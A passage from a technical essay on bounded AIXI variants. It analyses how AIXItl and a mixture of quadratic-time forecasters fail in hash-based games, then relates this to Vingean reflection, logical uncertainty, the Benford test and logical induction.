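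in every cycle and after every possible history. The sum includes each environment program $q$ that would have produced the percepts so far, and $r_k,\dots,r_m$ are the rewards that $p$ would receive from $q$.

Besides $l$ and $t$, which now limit the programs that choose actions, AIXItl has a third bound, $l_P$, on the length of proofs. It works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, go through all strings of $l_P$ bits and keep every program that one of these strings proves valid.
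2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for at most $t$ steps. If a program has not answered by then, set its claim to 0 and its action to an arbitrary one.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

AIXItl limits only the programs that choose actions, although Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, criticises it for limiting the description length of the environment. A slow environment program still counts towards $V_k^p$, and a fast program can include it in a claim if the fast program can establish the slow program's output without running it.

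The proof search takes on the order of $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle takes on the order of $2^l\,t$ steps. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which contains an earlier version of the algorithm, gives $l_P\,2^{l_P}$ for the search. If $l$ is 10,500 bits, AIXItl may have to run up to about $2^{10{,}500}$ programs in every cycle. The description of AIXItl is very short because its length grows only with the logarithm of $l\cdot t\cdot l_P$.

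### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Hutter's optimality theorem compares AIXItl with any program $p$ of at most $l$ bits that needs at most $t$ steps per cycle and has a proof of validity of at most $l_P$ bits. After every history, the claim that AIXItl acts on is at least as high as $p$'s claim, because AIXItl runs $p$ among its programs and picks the highest claim.

The theorem is about claims, and a program can play well without being able to claim much. "Always press 1", a tiny program, earns every dollar in the SHA-512 game. If it always outputs a claim of 0, it is valid, but this claim gives AIXItl no reason to follow it. Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high claims. He doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, any program finds good actions without justifying them somehow, but concedes that this justification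 may not yield a good estimate of $V_k^p$ in a reasonable time.

AIXItl may also receive less reward than its selected program claims. A valid claim is based on that program choosing all later actions too, but AIXItl selects a program again in each cycle. If a good program runs out of time in the next cycle and its claim drops as a result, AIXItl may switch to a worse program with a higher claim.

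### Why the value is not normalised

$V_k^p$ is not quite an expected reward. For that, we would have to divide it by the total weight of the environment programs that fit the history,

$$N=\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Hutter includes this normaliser when he ranks agents by their expected reward under AIXI's mixture, but drops it for AIXItl. Dropping $N$ does not change which program is truly best, because $N$ is the same for every $p$, but it makes claims much easier to prove.

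To prove a lower bound on $V_k^p$, it is enough to find some environment programs that reproduce the history and add up their contributions. Rewards are never negative in Hutter's model, so any program the search has missed can only raise the total. (With negative rewards, a missed program could lower it. Katayama notes that only AIXItl needs this restriction and that it is easy to remove.)

A lower bound on the ratio $V_k^p/N$ would also require an upper bound on $N$, which means showing that nearly all other programs fail to reproduce the history, including programs that run for a very long time before printing anything. The next-bit probabilities of $M$ are ratios of the same kind, and Leike and Hutter show in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that these cannot be approximated from above or from below.

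Normalised claims could also make AIXItl choose a worse action, because one program might be selected over another only for proving a tighter bound on $N$.

The LessWrong post refers to provable lower bounds on expected utility but does not specify whether they are normalised. Under Hutter's definition, a rival hypothesis can only raise the claim for pressing 0, not reduce the claim for pressing 1. The argument therefore depends on which environment programs each claim can include.

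### The argument from an unverifiable hash

Suppose AIXItl has played 100 rounds and now sees $h_{101}$, but not yet $s_{101}$. For simplicity, suppose also that it plans only for the current round. In the earlier example, the hash hypothesis is a program of 10,200 bits that reads 256 more bits for each string $s$. With the correct 101 strings included, its total length is 36,056 bits, so the true value of pressing 1 is at least $2^{-36{,}056}$. Such small values are not a problem, because AIXItl only compares claims with each other.

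To count this environment program towards its claim, a policy program has to establish that the environment program prints $h_{101}$, and the only known way to do that is to find $s_{101}$. It cannot assume that a suitable $s_{101}$ exists, because a valid claim has to be correct after every possible history, including histories in which the 101st string is not the hash of any 256-bit string. A policy program without enough time to search cannot determine whether the string is such a hash.

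A program that hasn't found $s_{101}$ can therefore count only environments that print $h_{101}$ whether or not it is a hash. The post suggests one in which the first 100 strings are hashes and the 101st is random. This environment has to include all 512 bits of $h_{101}$ and about 15 bits to specify the round in which the hashes stop, so it is 271 bits longer than the hash hypothesis with the correct strings.

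But an environment that treats round 101 as special can just as easily reverse the reward in that round. Let $c$ be the number of bits the reversal adds.

| Environment after 100 rounds and $h_{101}$ | Length in bits | Rewarded button | Can a claim include it without $s_{101}$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every string is a hash | 36,056 | 1 | no |
| 100 hashes, then a random string | 36,327 | 1 | yes |
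| The same, with the reward reversed in round 101 | $36{,}327+c$ | 0 | yes |
| Every string is random | 77,512 | 1 | yes |

Without $s_{101}$, the highest claim for button 1 is about $2^{-36{,}327}$, and the highest claim for button 0 is about $2^{-36{,}327-c}$. Reversing the reward seems to need an extra instruction, which would make $c$ positive. But according to the post, the reversed version might be shorter in the programming language that defines the mixture. If $c$ is $-5$, the claim for button 0 is 32 times as high as the claim for button 1, and AIXItl presses 0.

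Experience does not correct this mistake. Seeing $s_{101}$ and no dollar rules out a reversal in round 101, but a reversal in round 102 fits the history as well as before. Each further round adds 256 bits to both competing environments, so the difference between them stays at about $c$ even after a million rounds.

AIXI does not have this problem, because its mixture includes the hash hypothesis with the correct $s_{101}$. That hypothesis contains no round number, so a reversal in round $n$ has to overcome a penalty of about $K(n)$ bits. In AIXItl's comparison, both environments contain the round number, so the penalty cancels.

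The post concludes that AIXItl handles logical uncertainty badly. Whether $h_{101}$ is a hash is a mathematical fact that the agent has no time to determine. After 100 hashes in a row, the reasonable assumption is that the next string is one too, but AIXItl cannot act on an assumption it has not proved. (Logical induction, described below, does assign probabilities to such unproved statements.)

### The objection that the hash is irrelevant

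A commenter on the post expected AIXItl to fail on hashes only if it also failed on random noise, because the strings do not affect the reward.

The post's author replied with a thought experiment. If a reliable test showed that the latest $h$ was not a hash, we would know that the game had changed since the earlier rounds, and might reasonably change our strategy. According to the author, AIXItl treats a string that it cannot prove to be a hash as if it had failed such a test.

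The figures above support the author's comparison with noise. If all the strings were random, the environment that best explained the first 100 rounds would also allow any $h_{101}$ without specifying a round number. The highest claim for button 1 would be about $2^{-77{,}512}$, and a reversal in round 101 would need about 15 more bits for the round number. Even if the language made reversals 5 bits shorter to describe, the claim for button 1 would be about a thousand times as high as the claim based on a reversal, so AIXItl can succeed on noise and fail on hashes.

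However, the reply does not establish that AIXItl presses 0. A person who learned that $h_{101}$ was not a hash would probably still press 1, because nothing suggests that the reward has changed. AIXItl also presses 1 whenever $c$ is positive.

The commenter's intuition is correct for an agent that does not have to predict the strings. An online mixture that takes $h$ and $s$ as inputs and predicts only the rewards would give "the reward equals the button" the same weight whether or not $h_{101}$ was a hash. A hypothesis that reverses this rule in round 101 would again need extra bits to specify the round number.

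Hutter's simpler design also avoids the problem, at least in theory. Its hypotheses must compute probabilities within $t$ steps, so as far as anyone knows they can predict $h$ no better than by treating it as 512 random bits in every round. They would give a string that is not a hash the same probability as a real hash, and no round would be special. But the design averages over all possible percepts, each made up of a reward, a 256-bit string and a 512-bit hash. Going through all $2^{769}$ of them would take far longer than inverting SHA-512.

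### When the argument fails

The argument depends on the sign of $c$, which depends on the reference machine. On a machine that favours the unreversed rule, AIXItl presses 1 in every round, but this is because of the choice of machine, not the rounds it has played. The post does not give a machine with a negative $c$ or calculate any program lengths.

It also requires that no program can find $s_{101}$ in time. If $t$ allows about $2^{256}$ hash evaluations, a single short program can try every string, find the correct one, and prove a claim of $2^{-36{,}056}$ for button 1. This is $2^{271}$ times the best claim without $s_{101}$, so no plausible value of $c$ could outweigh it. If the search finds no preimage, the program can make a lower claim.

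Hutter makes a similar point about encryption. With enough preparation time, AIXItl could in theory factor an RSA public key once and then decrypt messages easily. The SHA-512 game uses a new string each round, so solving one round does not help with the next. Programs may keep notes between cycles and could gradually build a table of hashes, but a complete table would have $2^{256}$ entries.

A large $l$ defeats the argument even if $t$ is small, because AIXItl runs all valid programs of up to $l$ bits. For each 256-bit string $s$, there is a program that contains $s$, hashes it, and compares the result with the latest $h$. If they match, the program outputs the high claim for button 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. Each of these programs is valid, and each is fast because it tries only one string. Together they try all $2^{256}$ strings, so if $l$ and $l_P$ leave room for the programs and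 their proofs, one of them contains the correct string in each round and wins.

A higher limit on program length can make up for a lower limit on time, and vice versa. A program that contains $j$ bits of $s$ has to try only $2^{256-j}$ strings, so if $t$ allows a million hashes per cycle, 236 built-in bits are enough. In the example, any program that checks the earlier hashes needs about 10,000 bits for SHA-512. AIXItl with an $l$ of 11,000 bits would probably have room for another 236 bits and would press 1.

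A very small $l$ may also prevent the failure. If no program is long enough to contain SHA-512, none can verify that the earlier strings were hashes. The best available claims then treat all the strings as noise, and button 1 wins as it does in the game with random strings. So the failure seems to need an $l$ within a range of only a few hundred bits, large enough for a program to describe the hash function but too small for it to include most of an input as well.

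Katayama removes both limits in an agent called UCAI. Its environments are programs in languages where every program eventually stops, so it can compute the value of each action to any precision. In the SHA-512 game, that computation would eventually include the program with the correct $s_{101}$. But that program's weight is about $2^{-36{,}056}$, so UCAI would have to compute the values to more than 36,000 binary digits to take the program into account.

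### What would turn the argument into a theorem

A theorem would need a hash function that AIXItl cannot invert even with all its programs combined. SHA-512 with 256-bit inputs is too small for large $l$, so we could use a function with $L$-bit inputs and $2L$-bit hashes, where $L$ is much larger than $l+\log_2 t$. We must assume that about $2^l\,t$ steps are not enough to distinguish its hashes from random strings with any noticeable success. If $L=10\,l$, the function has to withstand at least $2^{L/10}$ steps. This is a stronger assumption than the usual one in cryptography, which covers only polynomial-time attacks.

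Under this assumption, the validity requirement limits the claims for button 1. Let $B$ be an upper bound on the true value of pressing 1 after a typical string that is not a hash. Valid programs that press 1 never output claims above $B$ after such a string. If some of them output claims above $B$ after real hashes, one could use their claims to distinguish hashes from random strings, which the assumption rules out. So in nearly every round, the highest claim for button 1 is at most $B$.

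We still need a reference machine on which a fast program can prove a claim above $B$ for button 0. We can model it on the dogmatic prior. To make the failure last for $N$ rounds, we give about half of the total weight to an environment that normally prints hashes and rewards button 1, but in each round has a $1/N$ chance of printing a random string and rewarding button 0 instead. All other environments share a total weight $\varepsilon$ much smaller than $1/N$.

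After a string that is not a hash, the main environment gives no reward for pressing 1, so only the environments with weight $\varepsilon$ contribute to $B$. A claim for button 0 can include the main environment's random-string case, and it is valid even if the string is a hash, because a random string can take any value. A program can compute the claim just by checking the earlier hashes and applying a formula, so a proof of its validity should be short enough for a reasonable $l_P$. AIXItl would then press 0 in nearly all $N$ rounds.

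AIXI with the same machine would press 1 in nearly all of them. When the string is a real hash, the main environment is at least $2^L$ times as likely to have produced it by hashing as by printing a random string, and AIXI's mixture reflects this without any search.

This would prove that the failure can occur, but only on a machine built to produce it. For an ordinary programming language, a proof would also have to show that environments with the reversed reward have more weight than those with the usual reward. They probably have less, because reversing the reward normally takes an extra instruction.

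## A betting game in which predicting the hash input misleads the agent

AIXItl's failure in the SHA-512 game depends on how the programming language encodes a reversed reward. Jessica Taylor described a second game, the hash betting game, in the LessWrong post that suggested random trials with probability $1/(i+1)$. In this game, a time-limited agent fails regardless of the language, because it tries to predict the input of a hash before it predicts the reward.

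### The rules

In round $i$, the game draws a random string $s_2$ of $i$ bits. With probability 0.9, the string $s_1$ is the hash of $s_2$. Otherwise, $s_1$ is an unrelated random string of the same length. The agent sees $s_1$, chooses action 0 or 1, and then sees $s_2$ and its reward. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 if $s_2$ hashes to $s_1$, and 0 otherwise.

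Choosing action 1 every time earns 0.9 per round on average. Taylor believes that no fast strategy does better in the long run if the hash functions are suitable, but does not prove it. Each action affects only the current round's reward, so an agent can play well if it correctly predicts the next reward for each action. Taylor calls such games betting environments.

The strings get longer so that inverting the hash eventually takes too long for any hypothesis with a fixed polynomial time limit. The game therefore needs a family of hash functions $h_i$, one for each length, where inverting $h_i$ takes on the order of $2^i$ steps.

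An agent with unlimited time could earn slightly more than 0.9 per round. If $h_i$ behaves like a random function, about 37% of all $i$-bit strings have no preimage. In about 3.7% of rounds, $s_1$ is an unrelated string with no preimage, so action 1 is certain to pay nothing. An AIXI that has learned the rules would choose action 0 in those rounds and average about 0.918 per round overall.

### A mixture of quadratic-time forecasters

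The agent in Taylor's post predicts with a mixture of forecasters. A forecaster of length $\ell$ has prior weight $2^{-\ell}$, and its running time may grow at most in proportion to the square of the number of bits it reads. The agent uses the mixture to predict the observations and rewards that would follow each action, then chooses the action with the higher expected next reward, except in occasional random trials.

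By round 100, the strings seen so far total about 10,000 bits, so a hypothesis can take about $10^8$ steps for each prediction, times a constant. Inverting a 100-bit hash takes about $10^{30}$ steps.

This limit applies only to the hypotheses. Even with unlimited time to combine their forecasts, the agent will still choose the wrong action.

### Why the agent chooses action 0

After many rounds, the hypotheses with the most weight treat $s_1$ as random bits. They also predict the reward of action 1 correctly once $s_2$ is visible, since the prediction requires computing only a single hash. Taylor argues that this happens because a hypothesis lacking one of these properties loses to a slightly longer variant that has it, by a margin that grows without limit.

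Between $s_1$ and the reward comes $s_2$. To predict it from $s_1$, a hypothesis would have to invert the hash, and no quadratic-time program can do that for long strings. If the hypothesis treats a 20-bit $s_2$ as 20 coin tosses, each possible string has probability $2^{-20}$. The expected reward of action 1 is then

$$\sum_{s_2} P(s_2\mid s_1)\,r(s_1,s_2,1)\;\approx\;2^{-20}\;\approx\;0.000001,$$

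because only about one string in the sum has a reward of 1. The true expected reward is 0.9. The agent compares one millionth with 0.5 and chooses action 0.

As in the SHA-512 game, a hypothesis can search for the last few bits of $s_2$ once the others are visible. If it searches for the last 10 of 20 bits, it must still guess the first 10, so it assigns a match a probability of about $2^{-10}$ before $s_2$ appears. This raises the expected reward to about 0.001, which is still far too low.

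No quadratic-time hypothesis can do much better on long strings. Suppose a hypothesis assigns probability $v$ to a match. Sampling $s_2$ bit by bit from its forecasts takes about $i^5$ steps in round $i$, and about $1/v$ samples will probably include a preimage of $s_1$. We can therefore use the hypothesis to invert the hash in about $i^5/v$ steps. If inversion takes at least $2^i$ steps, $v$ is at most about $i^5\,2^{-i}$, which is about $10^{-20}$ for 100-bit strings.

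### The agent plays well until it learns the hash rule

One hypothesis in the mixture, the frequency rule, would lead to the right choice. It treats both strings as coin tosses and predicts that action 1 pays 1 with probability 0.9, whatever $s_2$ is. Its weakness is that it still predicts 0.9 after $s_2$ has revealed the answer.

| Hypothesis | Log loss on $s_2$, 20 bits | Log loss on the reward of action 1 | Expected reward of action 1 before $s_2$ appears |
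|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency rule | 20 | 0.469 | 0.9 |
| Hash rule without a search | 20 | 0 | about 0.000001 |
| Hash rule that searches for the last 10 bits | about 11 | 0 | about 0.001 |

The hash rule needs a longer program, so the frequency rule starts with more weight. If the hash functions add 10,000 bits, the agent at first chooses action 1 and earns 0.9 per round. Each time it chooses action 1, the hash rule without a search gains 0.469 bits on average, so it overtakes the frequency rule after about 21,300 rounds. The version that searches for the last 10 bits gains about 9.5 bits per round and overtakes it after roughly 1,060 rounds. From then on, the agent chooses action 0.

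The frequency rule's share does not recover later, because every further trial of action 1 reduces it. The frequency rule assigns probability 0.9 to a reward of 1 and 0.1 to a reward of 0, while the hash rule assigns probability 1 to whichever reward occurs.

So more data makes the agent's choices worse, even though its log loss improves. The mixture still dominates every quadratic-time hypothesis. The agent fails because a hypothesis can have low log loss on the observations in the order they arrive and still yield a badly wrong answer to a question that skips one of them.

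### Why exploration does not help

AIXI with a dogmatic prior can fail because it never tries the better action. Taylor's agent does try action 1, in its early rounds and in later random trials, and about nine in ten of these trials give a reward of 1. The results are in its history, but the hypotheses with the most weight predict the reward from $s_2$, so they don't use how often action 1 was rewarded.

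These rewards are not evidence against the hash rule either, because the rule predicts each of them correctly once $s_2$ is visible. Its forecast for $s_2$ is wrong. Under the coin-toss forecast, a 20-bit match would occur about once in a million rounds, but in the game it occurs in nine rounds out of ten.

A fast program can detect this error by counting matches. By Yao's argument, any fast test that distinguishes the forecasts from the real data must lead to a better prediction of some bit of $s_2$. In this game, the last bit is the easiest to predict, because a program that sees the other 19 can usually find it by computing two hashes. The mixture learns to make this prediction, but the agent has to estimate the value of action 1 before any of $s_2$ appears, so the prediction comes too late to affect that estimate.

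### Predicting the reward first

The agent could also skip $s_2$ and predict the reward directly from $s_1$ and the action. For a single probability distribution, the laws of probability make the two methods equal:

$$\sum_{s_2}P(s_2\mid s_1)\,P(r=1\mid s_1,s_2,a=1)\;=\;P(r=1\mid s_1,a=1).$$

(The choice of action does not affect $s_2$, so the first factor does not include it.)

Each forecaster in Taylor's mixture also defines a single distribution and satisfies this equation. But the program never computes the right-hand side, because it predicts the bits in the order they arrive. Getting a reward prediction from it before $s_2$ arrives requires computing the sum, which is wrong if the forecast for $s_2$ is wrong. A separate program trained to predict the reward from $s_1$ alone would output 0.9.

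Log loss shows where the two orders differ. The figures below are for 20-bit strings and action 1, assuming for simplicity that every $s_1$ has exactly one preimage.

| Predictor | $s_2$ first, then the reward | Reward first, then $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | 2.469 + 0 = 2.469 bits | 0.469 + 2 = 2.469 bits |
| Fast, without a search | 20 + 0 = 20 bits | 0.469 + 20 = 20.469 bits |

With unlimited time, a predictor finds the preimage of $s_1$ and assigns it a probability of 0.9. If it predicts the reward first, it loses 0.469 bits on the reward, then 20 bits on $s_2$ in the one round in ten without a match. Predicting $s_2$ first gives the same total loss, and action 1 has an estimated value of 0.9 in either order.

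A fast predictor loses 20 bits on $s_2$ in either order, because knowing there is a match does not help it find the matching string. If it predicts $s_2$ first, it can then predict the reward without further loss, so this order has the lower total loss. Ranking hypotheses by their total log loss, as the mixture does, therefore does not favor the order that leads to the right action.

One commenter on the post said that the agent should first predict the reward, using the frequency of 0.9, and only then try to invert the hash and fail. More generally, the commenter suggested that the more approximate a prediction is, the less it should influence the final answer. The commenter found this somewhat unsatisfying because the agent would still not obviously be reasoning about the hash in abstract terms.

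### Checking a probability and drawing a sample

A second commenter traced the failure to a difference between two tasks. Let $[h(s_2)=s_1]$ be 1 if $s_2$ hashes to $s_1$ and 0 otherwise. If every $s_1$ has exactly one preimage, the correct distribution of a 20-bit $s_2$ is

$$d(s_2\mid s_1)=0.9\,[h(s_2)=s_1]+0.1\cdot 2^{-20}.$$

A program can compute this probability for any given $s_2$ with a single hash. To sample from the distribution, it would have to find the matching string by inverting the hash. A program that can evaluate $d$ is therefore fast and exactly right, but a forecaster that predicts one bit at a time cannot use it, because the probability of the first bit is a sum over half of all possible strings.

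Even an agent that had the formula for $d$ would struggle to estimate the value of action 1 from it. Suppose it tries 1,000 random strings, adds up $d(s_2\mid s_1)$ for those that match, and scales the result up to all $2^{20}$ strings. There is only about a one in a thousand chance that the matching string is among them, so the estimate is almost always 0 and occasionally about 944. Its average is the correct 0.9, but a single estimate is useless. The commenter called this the curse of dimensionality, since one point among a vast number contributes nearly all of the expected reward.

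Taylor agreed that this gap was part of the problem but did not know how to score hypotheses that assign a probability to a whole observation at once. A forecaster's probabilities for the next bit add up to 1, so its probabilities for whole strings do too. But a program that outputs one number per string could output 1 for every string and appear to have no log loss. Checking that its numbers add up to 1 takes $2^i$ evaluations. Even the formula for $d$ needs a correction when some strings have several preimages and others have none, and counting preimages is as hard as finding them.

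A mixture of fast samplers would give action 1 its correct value, because it contains a program that samples the two strings and the reward from their correct joint distribution. But as with the earlier sampler mixtures, computing that value would take far too long.

### Ignoring the second string

Taylor's own fix is to run the same algorithm on a history that omits $s_2$, so its hypotheses have to predict the reward from $s_1$ and the action. Without $s_2$, the hash rule has no advantage, so the frequency rule keeps its lead and the agent chooses action 1.

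Leaving out $s_2$ also discards useful information. When the agent chooses action 0, $s_2$ shows whether action 1 would have won. An agent that ignores $s_2$ can learn how often action 1 wins only by choosing it. If the agent starts out preferring action 0 and tries action 1 only in the random trials, it will try action 1 fewer than four times on average in the first thousand rounds. The first commenter's proposal avoids this loss, because an agent that predicts the current reward before the current $s_2$ can still use the $s_2$ strings from earlier rounds.

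Both repairs work because nothing the agent does after seeing $s_2$ affects the reward. Taylor did not know whether direct prediction of the reward would extend beyond betting environments. A small change to the game shows the difficulty. Suppose that after choosing action 1 and seeing $s_2$, the agent must say whether the two strings match, and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Action 0 now gives a reward of 0.6. An agent that can compute the hash will always answer correctly, so action 1 is worth 1.

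In this version, the sum over $s_2$ gives the right value. The agent's forecast for $s_2$ is as wrong as before, but this does no harm because the agent expects to answer correctly whichever string appears. Direct prediction, however, can fail. If the agent answered randomly in its earlier trials of action 1, half of those answers earned a reward, and a forecast based on that frequency would make it choose action 0. The agent needs to predict the reward for its future answers, which may be better than its past ones.

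AIXI's formula handles such cases by alternating between averaging over percepts and choosing the best next action. An agent that plans several steps ahead therefore cannot simply leave out the later percepts, and neither order of prediction is right for every game.

### Learning from generated examples

A different repair keeps the whole history but trains the predictor on examples. It uses an optimal predictor scheme, which *Optimal predictor schemes* introduces as a predictor with an extra parameter for the computing resources it may use. Roughly, the scheme is optimal if no predictor with similar resources has a noticeably smaller average error.

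*Bounded Solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes* applies this idea to a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction. The algorithm tests each program in a list of short programs many times. In each test, it generates a problem with an answer that is correct on average, then measures the program's error. It makes the actual prediction with the program that has the lowest average error.

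In the hash betting game, such a problem could consist of $s_1$ and action 1, with the reward as the answer. It is easy to generate because the algorithm can choose $s_2$ before computing $s_1$. A program that always answers 0.9 has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.9 for one that always answers 0. No program in the list can invert the hash, so always answering 0.9 is close to the best available strategy. The generated answers need not be exact, since errors that average out do not change which program ranks first.

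According to the post, its predictor avoids Taylor's problem because it can depend directly on the coin tosses behind the earlier bits. An agent that used this predictor to estimate each action's reward would choose action 1. This result is asymptotic, and the step from the universal distribution to a particular source relies on a claim that the post describes as probably a theorem but does not prove in detail.

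### Vingean reflection

Taylor presents the game as a simple model of a problem in Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about a smarter agent, such as a future version of oneself, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. The name comes from the Vingean principle that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains this principle in its summary of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

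The standard example is the chess computer Deep Blue. *Vingean reflection* describes how its programmers decided to run it against Garry Kasparov without knowing which moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible games and concluded from this that it would try to win, and do so competently.

In the betting game, we can think of $s_1$ as a problem and $s_2$ as the answer given by a hash-inverting machine that is right nine times out of ten. The agent cannot work out the machine's answer, so it spreads its probability over every possible string and concludes that the machine will almost certainly fail. Someone who made the same mistake about Deep Blue would treat all its legal moves as equally likely because they couldn't predict its next one, and would expect it to play like a beginner.

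The frequency rule avoids this mistake by predicting the result without predicting the answer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes similar reasoning about agents. If an agent's past actions led to consequences that we can describe compactly, we may expect similar consequences in future even if we cannot predict its next action. *Self modeling and motivated value selection* (Hibbard, 2015) applies this reasoning to an agent's own future self, in an email exchange between Hibbard and Fallenstein. A resource-bounded variant of AIXI might notice that its average score rises each time it gets better hardware, and could use this pattern to value the next upgrade without computing what it will do afterwards.

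Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, does not reflect the Vingean principle. They review work on agents that use formal proofs instead. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an agent reasoning this way should refer to its successor's observations, thoughts and actions only inside quantifiers. The agent proves that whatever action its successor takes will be good, without proving which action that will be.

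A statement of this form does not require computing the successor's choice, but proofs have their own difficulties. *Vingean Reflection*, a separate list of open problems, names two. In the Löbian obstacle, a theorem of logic prevents an agent from fully trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. In the procrastination paradox, an agent can put off its goal forever because it trusts its successor to achieve it. The list describes constructions that solve both. None of this would settle what to do in the betting game, where the machine fails in one round out of ten and no proof can guarantee success. The agent needs a statement about all possible answers that holds with probability 0.9.

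The parallel also has limits. In the betting game, the agent can check each answer with one hash, and after a thousand rounds it has a long record of similar cases. An agent about to build its first smarter successor has no such record and may be unable to check whether the successor's actions were good. Taylor left it to future research whether solutions to the game would carry over to that situation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which Taylor co-wrote, later presented one way to assign probabilities to the results of computations that are too long to run.

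## Learned frequencies for facts too costly to compute

In both hash games, a reasoner that has no time to check whether a string is a hash can estimate the probability from the frequency in earlier rounds. Every earlier string in the SHA-512 game was a hash, so the claim that the new string has a 256-bit preimage should get a probability near 1. In the hash betting game, nine bets in ten would have won, so the claim that the next one will win should get a probability of about 0.9. Action 1 is then clearly better than the certain reward of 0.5.

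### Logical uncertainty

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that are already settled but take a lot of computation to work out. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues explain it with the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the output because the input is a coin toss we did not see, and more thinking would not help. We may also be unsure because we have not had time to work out the result, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and in that case more thinking would help.

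In the SHA-512 game, it is a logical fact whether a string the agent has seen is a hash. The betting game involves both logical uncertainty and chance, because whether $s_1$ has a preimage is a logical fact, while coin tosses choose $s_2$.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow logical uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Every mathematical truth follows from 1+1=2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of every mathematical truth as of 1+1=2. I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Some later proposals apply the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. But as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out, this doesn't specify what probability B should have before the proof.

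People assign such probabilities anyway. In an example from *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), a friend sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers ten-to-one odds that the number is composite. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to about 22%, so the bet is worth taking. (The number is composite, equal to 271 × 28,099.) Kosoy finds it much less clear that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, because nobody knows how long a bet on it would take to resolve. Bets on hashes avoid this difficulty because computing one hash settles them once the input appears.

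The three theories below describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Under these theories, inverting SHA-512 on 256-bit inputs counts as easy, because $2^{256}$ steps is only a large constant. We therefore need a version of the SHA-512 game in which the strings get longer each round, as they do in the betting game.

The Benford test and logical induction also apply only to mathematical statements, so we must replace the coin tosses with the output of a fixed program that is too slow for the predictor to run. "The string in round $n$ has a preimage" is then a statement about that program, and it is easy to write down even if the string is hard to compute.

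### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) starts from numbers too large to write out. One arrow means exponentiation, so $3\uparrow 3 = 3^3 = 27$, and each further arrow repeats the previous operation. Two arrows give $3\uparrow\uparrow 3 = 3^{27}$, about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows give a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and we will probably never know its first digit.

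Every number $3\uparrow^n 3$ is a power of 3, and a fraction $\log_{10}2\approx 0.301$ of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, as Benford's law predicts. If we have no faster way to find the first digit of $3\uparrow^n 3$, the reasonable probability that it is a 1 is 0.301. An algorithm passes the Benford test if the probabilities it assigns to these statements approach $\log_{10}2$ as $n$ grows, while its running time stays within a set limit.

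An algorithm could pass by having 0.301 written into it. The generalised test therefore covers every irreducible pattern, meaning a sequence of provable or disprovable statements that looks like flips of a biased coin to any program within a time limit. Let $W$ be a program of $k(W)$ bits that selects some of the statements, and let $r(m,W)$ be the share of true ones among the first $m$ it selects. The pattern has probability $p$ if, for one constant $c$ and every $W$ and $m\ge 3$,

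$$|r(m,W)-p|\;<\;c\,k(W)\,\frac{\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt m}.$$

With $c=1$, if a 100-bit program selects 100 million statements, the share that are true must be within about 0.02 of $p$. Independent coin flips satisfy the condition with probability 1.

The algorithm that passes this test takes the number $N$ of a statement and outputs a probability. It tries the values $P=0,1/N,2/N,\dots,1$ and scores each one using pairs of short programs, $X$ and $Y$, that both select statement $N$. The score increases with the length of $X$ and with the gap between $P$ and the share of true statements among the earlier statements that both programs select. The gap counts for more when there are many such statements and for less when $Y$ is long. For each $P$, the algorithm finds the $X$ that minimizes the score for each $Y$, then the $Y$ that makes this minimum largest. It outputs the $P$ for which the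 resulting score is lowest.

If statement $N$ belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability $p$ and $X$ selects exactly that pattern, the score for $P$ close to $p$ stays below a constant for every $Y$. For any $P$ further from $p$, a $Y$ that selects the pattern eventually pushes the score above that constant, whatever $X$ is. The output therefore tends to $p$.

In the SHA-512 game, the statements "the string in round $n$ has a preimage" are all true, so they form an irreducible pattern with $p=1$. The statements "the bet in round $n$ pays" form an irreducible pattern with $p=0.9$ if no program within the time limit can select rounds with a different share of winning bets.

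These statements must refer to each string by its round number. If we number statements in order of length, a statement that spells out a 100-bit string has a number above $2^{100}$. Since the time limit for statement $N$ is at least $N$ steps, the algorithm would have roughly enough time to try every possible input.

*Fixing Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction (draft)*, an undated post, proposes a repair closer to Solomonoff's own method. It attributes the failure to programs that gain by repeating past mistakes to match earlier, weaker versions of themselves. The proposed repair is therefore to score programs only on a very sparse set of examples, but the post's author had already found an error in the argument.

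### Logical induction as a market

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement $\varphi$ pays one dollar if $\varphi$ is true, and $P_n(\varphi)$ is its price on day $n$. The algorithm takes a growing list of proved theorems as input and each day outputs a price for every statement, including those that may not be proved until much later.

The rivals are traders, programs that choose their trades for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. On a given day, a trader might buy four shares in 1+1=2 at 90 cents, sell three shares in 1+1≠2 at 5 cents, and sell one share in Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47.

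We value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to statements that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed level under any of these assignments but can rise without limit. For example, if the price of 1+1=2 stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the theorem was proved. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

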